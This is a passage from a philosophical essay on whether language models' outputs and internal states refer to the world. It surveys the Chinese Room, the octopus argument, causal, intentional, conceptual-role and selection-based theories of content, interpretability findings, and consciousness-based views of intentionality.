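3. Therefore the symbols in the robot's computer would have meaning.

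He answered it by moving the room into the robot:

1. Searle could do everything the robot's computer does. The camera's signals would reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he handed out would move the robot's arms without his knowing it.
2. He still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.
3. Therefore the robot's computer wouldn't understand them either.

Searle added that the reply gives up strong AI, because it no longer treats the program as sufficient. That is true, but a defender of representation can accept it, since most theories of content already appeal to causal relations with the world. His answer also relies again on the operator's ignorance. If a camera pointed at a hamburger produces a certain symbol, the camera connects the symbol to the hamburger whether or not the operator knows it.

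Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to each speaker in place of the other.

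1. The octopus has access only to the signals and the patterns among them.
2. Those patterns don't reveal what a signal such as "coconut" is about, or what the islanders intend to communicate with it.
3. Therefore the octopus can't learn what the signals mean.
4. A model trained only on text is in the octopus's position.
5. Therefore the model can't learn what words mean.

Bender and Koller's conclusion is about learning a language, and they define "meaning" as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the story to ask a different question, whether the octopus's messages have any meaning beyond what the islanders read into them.

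The two versions also differ on how well the octopus would do. Bender and Koller predicted that it would fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never come across a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they let the octopus succeed. Better model performance therefore can't refute their version, but the change gives up Bender and Koller's evidence that the octopus is missing something and leaves only the intuition that patterns aren't enough.

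### Words with a history

In a sense, the octopus receives more than patterns, because actual coconuts led the islanders to type "coconut". Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) build on this point in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine ants at a picnic that happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, so Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants have said nothing.

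Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about Peano is false. Mandelkern and Linzen use the theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed to explain how he can still refer to Peano. Luke got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to beeches with "beech", because other speakers can tell them apart.

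Language models learn from words with such histories. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words could refer to things in the world even if the model cannot find out the words' histories. They do not claim that the words do refer, because this depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the right way.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) think that a model's words can refer without any such membership. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, his name on the copy still refers to him, although nobody meant to copy it. They think single words in a model's output refer in the same way.

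A whole sentence needs more than meaningful words to be meaningful. A program that picked words at random might by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", which Lederman and Mahowald compare to sand that the wind has blown into letters. They think a language model's output is different because it is intelligible only if the training text is, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

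The photocopier example also shows that this answer establishes little about internal states. The copies refer to Shakespeare, but nothing in the machine represents him. So the word "Paris" in a model's output could refer to Paris even if every state inside the model were about text. Conversely, a network that steered aircraft to Paris might represent the city without ever producing a word. Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of a model's words derivative. A critic who thinks that all the meaning comes from people can agree, as long as she counts the people who wrote the training text as well as those who read the output.

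### Must a speaker intend anything?

Kripke himself required an intention. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you got the name through a chain that leads back to the emperor, but you don't refer to him when you call the aardvark. You have to intend to use the name as the people you got it from did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make this the basis of a general argument:

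1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models are meaningless.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they assume she is talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false. It would be true on her listeners' interpretation, so her intention must help to determine what her words mean. They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous, because any string of letters could have meant something else under other conventions, and a speaker's intentions connect her to one set of conventions.

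They accept that readers can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs. That is consistent with their conclusion, since a forester can learn a tree's age from rings that don't mean anything.

The intentions needn't be conscious. On their account, Sita has two concepts for the word "bat", and she means the animal because her concept of the animal led her to speak. This makes their second premise partly a claim about what happens inside a model, and one of their reasons for it is weak. They say a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment, but that is true only of the starting vector, which attention then changes according to the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues (2019) on BERT, an earlier language model, whose vectors for an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense.

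Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better reason. A transformer can process amino acid sequences or brain scans as readily as sentences, and it may have no way of encoding which of these its vectors stand for. Separate clusters for the two senses of "bat" are therefore not yet concepts of an animal and a piece of equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the meaning of the output depends on whether internal states are about the world, whereas Lederman and Mahowald think it needn't.

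Other philosophers try to explain reference without the intention. Millière and Buckner report that Koch (2025) thinks a model's design can replace it, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) holds that repeating a name mechanically can be enough to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some intention may be necessary, but they warn against requiring more of models than of young children, who refer to things without any theory of reference.

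### Names that nobody has used before

Borrowing reference from earlier human usage can't explain how a newly invented name refers. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had used it to refer to him before. They also describe a model that draws a picture with typed characters and names its parts. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because they didn't exist.

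People's intentions might supply the missing reference. A thermometer's maker intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought about, and a model's developers might likewise intend its words to refer. Or the user might intend the new name, "Marion Starlight", to refer to whoever fits the story. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would seem to refer even if the developers had built the model for some other purpose and a random process had produced the prompt.

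Readers' ability to learn about the world from a model's text isn't enough to show that the model's representations are about the world. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, whatever is going on inside. Having intentions would solve the problem of new names, but the model would then no longer be like a photocopier, and their first answer was attractive because it worked without assuming that the model has a mind.

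### Meaning from links between words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) question whether meaning needs reference. Millière and Buckner cite two of their examples, "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful although nobody can point to what they refer to. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, the part it plays in a network of related concepts. For example, part of the role of "north-west" is that if Paris is north-west of Rome, then Rome is south-east of Paris. Text is full of evidence about such links, so a model can learn them without seeing either city.

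One problem is holism. If a concept's meaning depends on all its links, changing any link could alter every meaning in the network. Someone who learned that Paris had opened a new metro line would then mean something slightly different by "Paris", "metro" and "city", and hardly any two people would mean the same thing by a word.

Another problem is that conceptual roles don't determine truth conditions, the conditions under which a sentence is true. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that seems exactly like ours, although the liquid called "water" there has a different chemical make-up. Suppose Twin Earth also has cities called Paris and Rome, and its people write exactly the sentences we write. If developers on both planets trained a model in the same way, the two models would have identical weights, and "Paris" would have the same links to other words in both. But the truth of each planet's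 sentences about Paris depends on its own Paris. On the causal theory, the two models' words refer to different cities because of their histories, and no one could detect this difference from the weights.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something besides consistency has to explain why ours fits the world. They do think structure can help. Patel and Pavlick (2022) drew small grids out of typed characters, showed language models which words went with a few positions of a marker, and tested the models on related words. GPT-3 could apply words it had seen no examples of, even on rotated grids, though smaller models could not. So GPT-3 seems to have learned how directions relate to one another. But since it could fit the same relations to a rotated grid, the relations alone didn't determine which way was north.

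The relations among the model's vectors might match the geography of Europe, as the relations among a rat's place cells match the places around it. Shea requires the model's success at some task to depend on the match, so whether the vectors represent Europe or only text depends largely on the task. If the task is to predict text, the match that explains success may be with patterns of words, and the match with geography may be a by-product. If the task is to tell travellers which way to go, the explanation has to include where the cities are. Millière and Buckner call it controversial whether language models exploit structural matches with the real world, and cite Williams (2025) on the question.

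### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer relies on theories in which a state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of tracking it.

A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly. People travelled between Paris and Rome, surveyed the land and wrote down what they found. If Paris had been somewhere else, they would have written different sentences, and the model would have developed different vectors. Its state therefore carries information about where Paris is, as well as about the text.

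The second condition is harder to meet. The first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting text. If nearly every writer put Paris south of Rome, training would favour a state that also put it there over one that had its true location. The state's function therefore seems to be tracking what people write. Millière and Buckner cite Butlin (2021) for the view that next-token prediction is, on the face of it, the wrong kind of task to give a state a function involving the world.

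A defender can reply that most writers get the location right, so keeping track of where Paris really is is a good way to predict what they write. But on Millikan's theory, the frog's state is about food because food kept the frog's ancestors alive. Training kept the model's state because it helped predict text accurately, and where what people write differs from the real geography, training rewards predicting what they write.

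Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later training on human rankings of a model's answers, may give the model's internal states the function of tracking the world and not only text. Suppose the model sometimes answers that Paris is south of Rome, and raters who know the true location mark those answers down. The updates then strengthen states that carry the true location, and do so because it is true. An answer can now fail even if it is a good guess about what people write. If this happens, the state has acquired the function of tracking where Paris is, and it is wrong whenever it places Paris south of Rome.

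Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some models trained only on text have states that are about the world, but they do not claim that these models understand anything. Whether their conclusion holds for a given state depends on how training affected that state, which someone would have to check. For example, a model might have formed its internal map of Europe before human raters gave feedback on its answers, and the feedback might have changed only how it answered.

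Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this later training also produce text that seems meaningful. This is a good objection to a theory of what a model's sentences mean, but a weaker one to a theory of what its internal states represent, because an untuned model's words might inherit their reference while its internal states were still only about text.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a different problem. Suppose a model is already so good that training on feedback leaves its weights unchanged. The models before and after feedback are then identical, yet on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view one might refer to Paris and the other not. Millikan's theory faces the same difficulty with the lightning-made copy of a man, and someone who accepts her answer to that case can accept it for models too. The problem is less hypothetical for models, however, because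 engineers copy them every day.

### Whose contact with the world?

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) argues that feedback doesn't give the model its own connection to the world, and that the model only relies on the rater's. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article replies to the version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper published in 2025.) A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world itself selects among frogs. The model's feedback comes instead from a rater, who compares a sentence with her own beliefs and scores it. The model receives only the score, which makes similar text more or less likely.

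He also distinguishes being caused by something in the distant past from being connected to it now. The frog's detector stops firing if someone removes the fly, but a language model's weights don't respond to the world this way. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside without protection would kill them, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air.

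Requiring a present connection is too strict for representation in general. Someone who learned where Paris is from an atlas has a belief about Paris, whatever is happening there today. The settlers' example even suggests that the model's states are about something beyond text. Cojocariu calls the model "a map of Earth carried to Mars", and such a map would still be about Earth.

His point about raters is harder to answer. If the raters also believed that Paris was south of Rome, they would reward the model for saying so, which suggests that training selects for agreement with raters rather than truth. One reply is that schoolteachers also mark geography tests by what they believe, and a pupil who learns from them still ends up with beliefs about Paris, not about her teachers' opinions. Cojocariu would say that the pupil already had experience of places and distances, and that language only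 coordinates with such experience. But this makes experience a condition of grounding, which the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea do not require.

### Where the theories put Paris

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions according to whether language models have inferential semantics (meaning from relations between pieces of text), referential semantics (a connection between words and the world), or both. He had defended the third position, which holds that a match in structure is enough for reference. The last two columns of the table apply each position to the text-only model.

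| Position | Defenders | "Paris" in the output | The internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | Searle; Bender and Koller | Means only what readers take it to mean | Not about the city |
| Inferential meaning only | Rapaport; Piantadosi and Hill | Has meaning through its links to other words | Has a conceptual role, but doesn't refer to the city |
| Reference through structure | Søgaard, in earlier work | Can refer to the city | About the city if the model's map matches closely enough |
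| Reference through chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald | Refers to the city, if the chain is of the right kind | Left open |
| Reference only after feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière | Can refer after training on feedback | About text before feedback, and possibly about the city afterwards |

The classification is a little too neat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with the first position about outputs, but their argument is about intentions rather than syntax. Cojocariu reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, in their 2025 version, that prediction by itself selects for states that track regularities in the world. If so, feedback isn't strictly necessary.

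Søgaard now defends a sixth position, on which structure naturally fixes what colour words are about and chains of use fix what names are about. On this view, "Paris" refers to Paris because of the word's history of use, while the model's grasp of "north-west" could come from the structure of its vectors.

His evidence for structure comes partly from translation. Researchers can line up the vectors for two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without giving the program any translated words, because the words are arranged similarly in both. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only relations within one language. But he calls the result "weak" referential semantics, since it connects a model's vectors to another representation of the world and not to the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière's complaint about the stored image of a football applies here too,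 because matching French vectors to Italian ones doesn't explain what either set is about.

### Cameras and tools

Many models now learn from images as well as text. In one common method, developers train a model to predict whether a picture and a caption belong together, so that the word "Paris" and photographs of the city end up with similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's representations to be about the world.

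Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings, just as a language model predicts the next token. Its representation of the word "football" would be richly linked to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. Yet the network, like a language model, would have learned from recordings of other people's contact with the world. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

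How much images change the answer therefore depends on the theory. On the causal theory, a photograph gives the model a causal link to Paris that doesn't depend on anyone's description of it. Images matter more on conceptual role theories. Millière and Buckner note that Ned Block's version required concepts to mediate between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, and images supply something like sensory inputs. On theories based on selection, images alone change little, because training still rewards the model for matching a record. If someone had swapped the captions on photographs of Paris and Rome, the model would learn the mistake.

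Suppose the text-only model can use a tool such as a live flight tracker. If an airport in Paris closes, the tracker's reply changes, and so do the model's activations. This gives the model the present connection to the world that Cojocariu says a language model lacks. But the reply still arrives as tokens, and Searle could treat it as he treated the signals from the robot's camera.

Using a tool doesn't by itself change what training selected the model's states to do, because the weights stay fixed. But developers could train the model on whether its actions succeed. Suppose it had to steer delivery drones from Rome to Paris, and the training program automatically received a signal when each drone arrived. A model that put Paris south of Rome would send its drones over the Mediterranean, and training would correct the state even if every writer and rater had made the same mistake. Butlin's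 doubt about next-token prediction and Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed judgements would not apply to states that such tasks depend on.

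## From representation to understanding and consciousness

A model that has learned to steer drones to Paris may well have an internal state that correctly represents where the city is, but the model might still understand nothing about Paris. A single state can represent something, whereas understanding belongs to a whole person or system and depends on what that person or system can do with many such states.

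### Thermostats and edges

A thermostat comes close to meeting Harding's three criteria for representation. The metal strip that controls the heating can even misrepresent the room's temperature, if someone holds a candle under it. Yet a thermostat doesn't understand heat, as Kim points out. It can only open or close a switch, and can't work out that someone has left a window open or that the milk on the table will go off.

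Parts of the brain can go wrong as the strip does, even though no engineer gave them their function. In the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, many neurons respond most strongly to an edge at a particular angle in a particular part of the view. Later areas use these responses to work out shapes, and the responses can lead to errors. After someone stares at lines that lean slightly left, upright lines seem to lean right for a while. A common explanation is that the neurons tuned to left-leaning lines have become less responsive.

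By Harding's criteria, this activity plausibly represents edges, and evolution gave it that function. But the primary visual cortex doesn't understand that an edge belongs to a door, or what doors are for. The woman looking at the door understands both, though she doesn't know which of her neurons are firing. Similarly, finding a representation inside a language model leaves open whether the model as a whole understands anything.

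### Three kinds of connection

Beckmann and Queloz start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". They divide this kind of understanding into three tiers, according to what a model connects, and look for a mechanism behind each.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. A model makes this connection with a feature, such as the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Training produces such a feature only if it improves the model's predictions. For example, a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if different words tend to follow mentions of them, and otherwise it won't.

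Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than a layer has neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons because their directions overlap. Three features can share two numbers, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, and "max(0, …)" turns the negative readings into 0. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once. This is usually the case in text, since a passage about the Eiffel Tower rarely mentions quantum physics.

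A feature has more connections than the thermostat's strip. When the feature for "cat" is active, later layers can also activate features for "mammal" and "furriness". Beckmann and Queloz cite philosophers who hold that grasping a concept largely consists in mastering such links. On this view, someone who grasps "bachelor" must connect it with "unmarried".

State-of-the-world understanding adds facts that could have been otherwise, such as where the bridge is. The mechanism is mostly in the layers of neurons that follow each attention step. In a simplified version, let g be 1 when a feature for "Golden Gate" is active, and b be 1 when a feature for "bridge" is active. One neuron computes

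h = max(0, g + b − 1),

which is 1 only when both are active, like h2 in the exclusive-or network. A large weight from h to the feature "in San Francisco" then stores the fact. If the text is about the Brooklyn Bridge, g is 0, h is 0 and the model adds nothing about San Francisco. In real models, each fact is spread over many neurons, but experiments that intervened on these layers confirmed that they do most of the recalling.

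A library's card index also links the bridge to its city, and nobody thinks the index understands either one. But in the model, the recalled feature can affect later computation, such as an answer about which airport to use. Beckmann and Queloz also include in this tier a model's ability to track a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with its board.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Its mechanism is a circuit, a group of components that carries out a reusable computation. One simple circuit completes repetitions. If "Harry Potter" occurs in a text and "Harry" appears again, one attention step has already marked "Potter" as the token that followed "Harry", and a later step finds the mark and makes "Potter" more probable. The circuit works equally well on random tokens, so it doesn't rely on a stored fact about Harry Potter. Still, Beckmann and Queloz don't think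 it amounts to grasping a principle.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, which replaced memorised sums with a method that uses angles. It did so only when training penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over a long list of answers. The network can handle new sums, and many philosophers treat that as a mark of understanding why something is so. But it can't apply the method to days of the week or explain why an answer is right, so it understands addition in a much narrower sense than a pupil would. The network is also a problem for Beckmann and Queloz's hierarchy, because they present principled understanding as the highest tier, built on the other two, and the network reaches it with almost no concepts and no knowledge of the world.

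### Many shallow methods at once

Large models usually combine several mechanisms rather than relying on one elegant circuit. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, another computed that its last two digits were 95, and a third computed that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model raised the probability of several sports because of the word "sport", and separately favoured basketball because of the name.

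Some critics think this patchwork rules out understanding, since scientists and philosophers have long valued explanations that cover many facts with few principles. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. A model doesn't have this limit, so it can use a thousand rules of thumb.

The reply is reasonable when the rules of thumb give the right answer. It is weaker when they override a better method, as in experiments on syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz also describe. Researchers found a circuit that followed the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content could overwhelm it. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument that apples are fruits than a valid argument that some apples are institutions. People show a similar bias, so this doesn't prove that models lack understanding altogether.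 But finding a circuit that follows a principle isn't enough to show that the model reasons by that principle, because other mechanisms may determine the answer.

### Kim's three dimensions

Kim also denies that understanding is a yes-or-no question, but he divides it differently. His structural dimension is how closely the relations among a system's internal states match relations in the world. It covers both the world models and the reasoning that Beckmann and Queloz describe. The self-modelling dimension is how far a system's reports about its internal states depend on those states. The phenomenal dimension is conscious experience, in the sense that there is something it is like to be in pain or to see red.

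| System | Structural | Self-modelling | Phenomenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Room | Near zero | Near zero | High |
| Models of molecules and materials | High | Minimal | Minimal |
| Current language models | High | Limited | Unknown |
| People | High | High | High |

One dimension can be present without another in people too. A strong chess player may see at a glance how the pieces relate but be unable to explain her judgement. Patients with blindsight, caused by damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can often guess correctly about objects there.

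Kim defines the structural dimension with a formula:

R_Z(f(w₁), f(w₂)) ≈ R_W(w₁, w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are things in the world, f pairs each with an internal state, R_W measures how w₁ and w₂ are related, and R_Z measures how their internal states are related. The condition alone is far too easy to meet, since even the coat pegs satisfy it for the populations of five cities. Kim would have to add Shea's requirement that the system exploit the match.

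His evidence for self-modelling comes mainly from Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, who added the direction for a concept such as "telescopes" to a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. The most capable model named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings, much more often than when Lindsey added a random direction. In another test, Lindsey inserted a word the model hadn't generated into its answer. The model described the word as unintended, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had also added the matching concept to its earlier activations. Song and colleagues (2025) found no sign that 21 openly available models had special access to their own knowledge of language. Even Lindsey's results don't establish that a model represents its own state, since adding the concept might only have made the model more likely to output the concept's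 name.

Kim's score for the Chinese Room mixes up two candidates for understanding, the man and the whole room. The man is conscious, but the low scores on the other two dimensions come from the rulebook and his ignorance of Chinese. If we scored him alone, he would do well on all three, since he knows a great deal about the world and himself. We could score the whole room instead, but we couldn't assume that it was conscious just because one of its parts was. So the example doesn't establish Kim's conclusion that a conscious system without the other two dimensions wouldn't understand.

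Kim takes no position on whether the structural and self-modelling dimensions would be enough for understanding without experience.

### Starting from the conversation

Cappelen and Dever take the opposite route. Beckmann and Queloz begin with mechanisms and ask whether these amount to understanding, whereas Cappelen and Dever begin with what anyone can observe in a conversation:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
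2. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
3. Anything that answers questions is acting, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
4. Therefore ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever treat the links between answering, knowing and intending as reliable evidence, not as definitions. If a student answers exam questions correctly, her teacher concludes that she knows the subject, although she could have guessed correctly by luck. By the same reasoning, they think Searle's room shows only that good answers could mislead us, which we already knew.

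The obvious objection is that Cappelen and Dever assume what they set out to prove. A sceptic denies that ChatGPT understands questions, so she won't accept as an observation that it does. They admit that evidence can be too close to the conclusion. For example, nobody could convince doubters that the Loch Ness monster exists by citing times when people saw it. They reply that no starting point would convince every sceptic, and that they start from how people without a theory to defend ordinarily react.

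They also offer a supporting argument:

1. People are excellent at detecting minds, so their judgement that something understands or believes is strong evidence that it does.
2. Very many people judge that language models understand and believe things.
3. Therefore, unless there is evidence against it, we should believe that they do.

They put our success rate at well over 99 per cent, because people rarely think that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one. They also argue that people mean these judgements literally. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back if challenged, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get to central London will stand by it.

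This success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because until recently almost everything that could hold a long, sensible conversation was a person. Someone who detected minds and someone who detected only fluent conversation would have made nearly the same judgements about neighbours and refrigerators. Language models are the first common case in which fluent conversation might occur without a mind, so we can't infer from past success which of the two people have been detecting. In response to a similar worry, Cappelen and Dever say that readers readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very unusual bodies. But fiction writers can stipulate that their creatures have minds.

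Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of the book. A sceptic may think that anything that understands must be conscious, and so that consciousness belongs among the links. She could then run the argument backwards and conclude that ChatGPT doesn't understand, since it isn't conscious.

### Does real content require consciousness?

The same critic can go further and say that the evidence from probes and edits is irrelevant, however much of it there is. Researchers may have found states that meet Harding's criteria, but on this view those states have genuine content only if they are conscious or suitably connected to consciousness.

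Searle came to hold a view like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on his account original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious, and that Chalmers took consciousness to be the real issue behind Searle's case against machines. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle called this link the connection principle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A thought is about its object in a particular way. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, if she doesn't know that they are the same.
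2. Facts about behaviour and the brain, described from the outside, never fully settle which way that is.
3. An unconscious belief, while it is unconscious, consists only of facts about the brain.
4. Therefore it can be about something in a particular way only because it could cause a conscious thought that is.

On Searle's view, a sleeping woman can believe that Paris is the capital of France because her brain state could produce that conscious thought. The activity in her primary visual cortex could not produce a conscious thought about the angle of an edge in the same way, so neuroscientists who say that it represents edges are only speaking as if it did.

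One can doubt the claim about outside facts. If the woman reaches for a bottle labelled "water" and ignores one labelled "H₂O", her behaviour is good evidence of how she thinks of what she wants. Searle would answer that other interpretations always remain possible. His account of the sleeping woman causes him more trouble, because her brain's ability to produce a conscious thought is a fact about her brain. Searle therefore allows a state to have content because of what it could cause, even while nothing conscious is going on. He then has to explain why causing a conscious thought can give a state content but guiding an action can't. Dennett made a related complaint, that Searle confused having meaning with being conscious of it.

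Other philosophers base content on experience more directly. On their view, a state can be about something because of what it is like to be in that state, which is called phenomenal intentionality. When someone sees a red ball, for example, the experience seems to present something red and round without anyone having to interpret it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology*, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for this view in an influential 2002 paper, and Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have since defended versions of it. Horgan and Tienson argued that a brain in a vat with exactly the same experiences as the person seeing the ball would share much of the content of that person's thoughts, even though it had never been near a ball.

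Woodward, who defends this approach, thinks that causal relations alone can't make a state about anything. If so, Dretske, Millikan and Shea all misidentified the source of content, and evidence that a model's states have the right causes and effects is not evidence that they have content. But the link between content and experience is disputed even for the senses. Mendelovici (2023) reports in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* that David Papineau holds that the conscious features of experiences don't by themselves give them conditions under which they are true.

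Defenders also differ over how much content depends on experience. The strongest version holds that all intentionality is phenomenal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* says that relatively few philosophers hold this view, though Mendelovici does. More moderate versions allow other states to have content by depending on conscious ones. The general theory is about actual intentional states, so it can allow that some possible states would have content without any connection to consciousness. The claim that a machine without experience could never represent anything therefore requires a stronger theory than many defenders of phenomenal intentionality accept.

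### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

The main difficulty is that people seem to have many more contentful states than conscious ones. The sleeping woman has thousands of beliefs. A patient with blindsight who correctly guesses an object's location seems to have a state about the object. Philosophers have answered in several ways, and each answer matters for language models.

Some deny that the unconscious states have content. They can accept that a state in the patient's brain carries information about the object and guides his guess, while denying that the state is about the object. On this view, a model's states would be in no worse a position than many states in a human brain, and a critic who denied that the model's states represent anything would have to say the same about the neurons that respond to edges.

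Others suggest that the states are conscious after all, though the person can't notice or report it. This saves the theory, but if a person can have an experience while sincerely denying it, the critic can no longer cite a lack of outward signs as evidence that a language model has no experiences.

A third group holds that unconscious states derive their content from something else. Searle says it comes from the conscious thoughts that a state could cause, while Kriegel says it comes from how an ideal interpreter would understand the state. Kriegel's proposal might also cover language models, since an ideal interpreter could read Othello-GPT's activations as being about the squares of a board. The activations would have only derived content, but on his account the same is true of the sleeping woman's beliefs.

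Suppose that one of these replies succeeds and a critic uses the theory against language models. Her argument is then:

1. Only a conscious state, or one suitably connected to consciousness, has genuine content.
2. No state in a language model is conscious or suitably connected to consciousness.
3. Therefore no state in a language model has genuine content.

Neither premise mentions weights. The claim about content, if true, applies to brains as well as computers, and philosophers argue for it from human experience. The fact that a language model consists of weights doesn't establish the claim about language models without a further reason to think that nothing made of weights could be conscious. Searle's reason was that consciousness depends on special causal powers of the brain. Someone who accepted the same theory of content but thought that the right kind of computation produces experience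 could conclude that the same model's states have genuine content.
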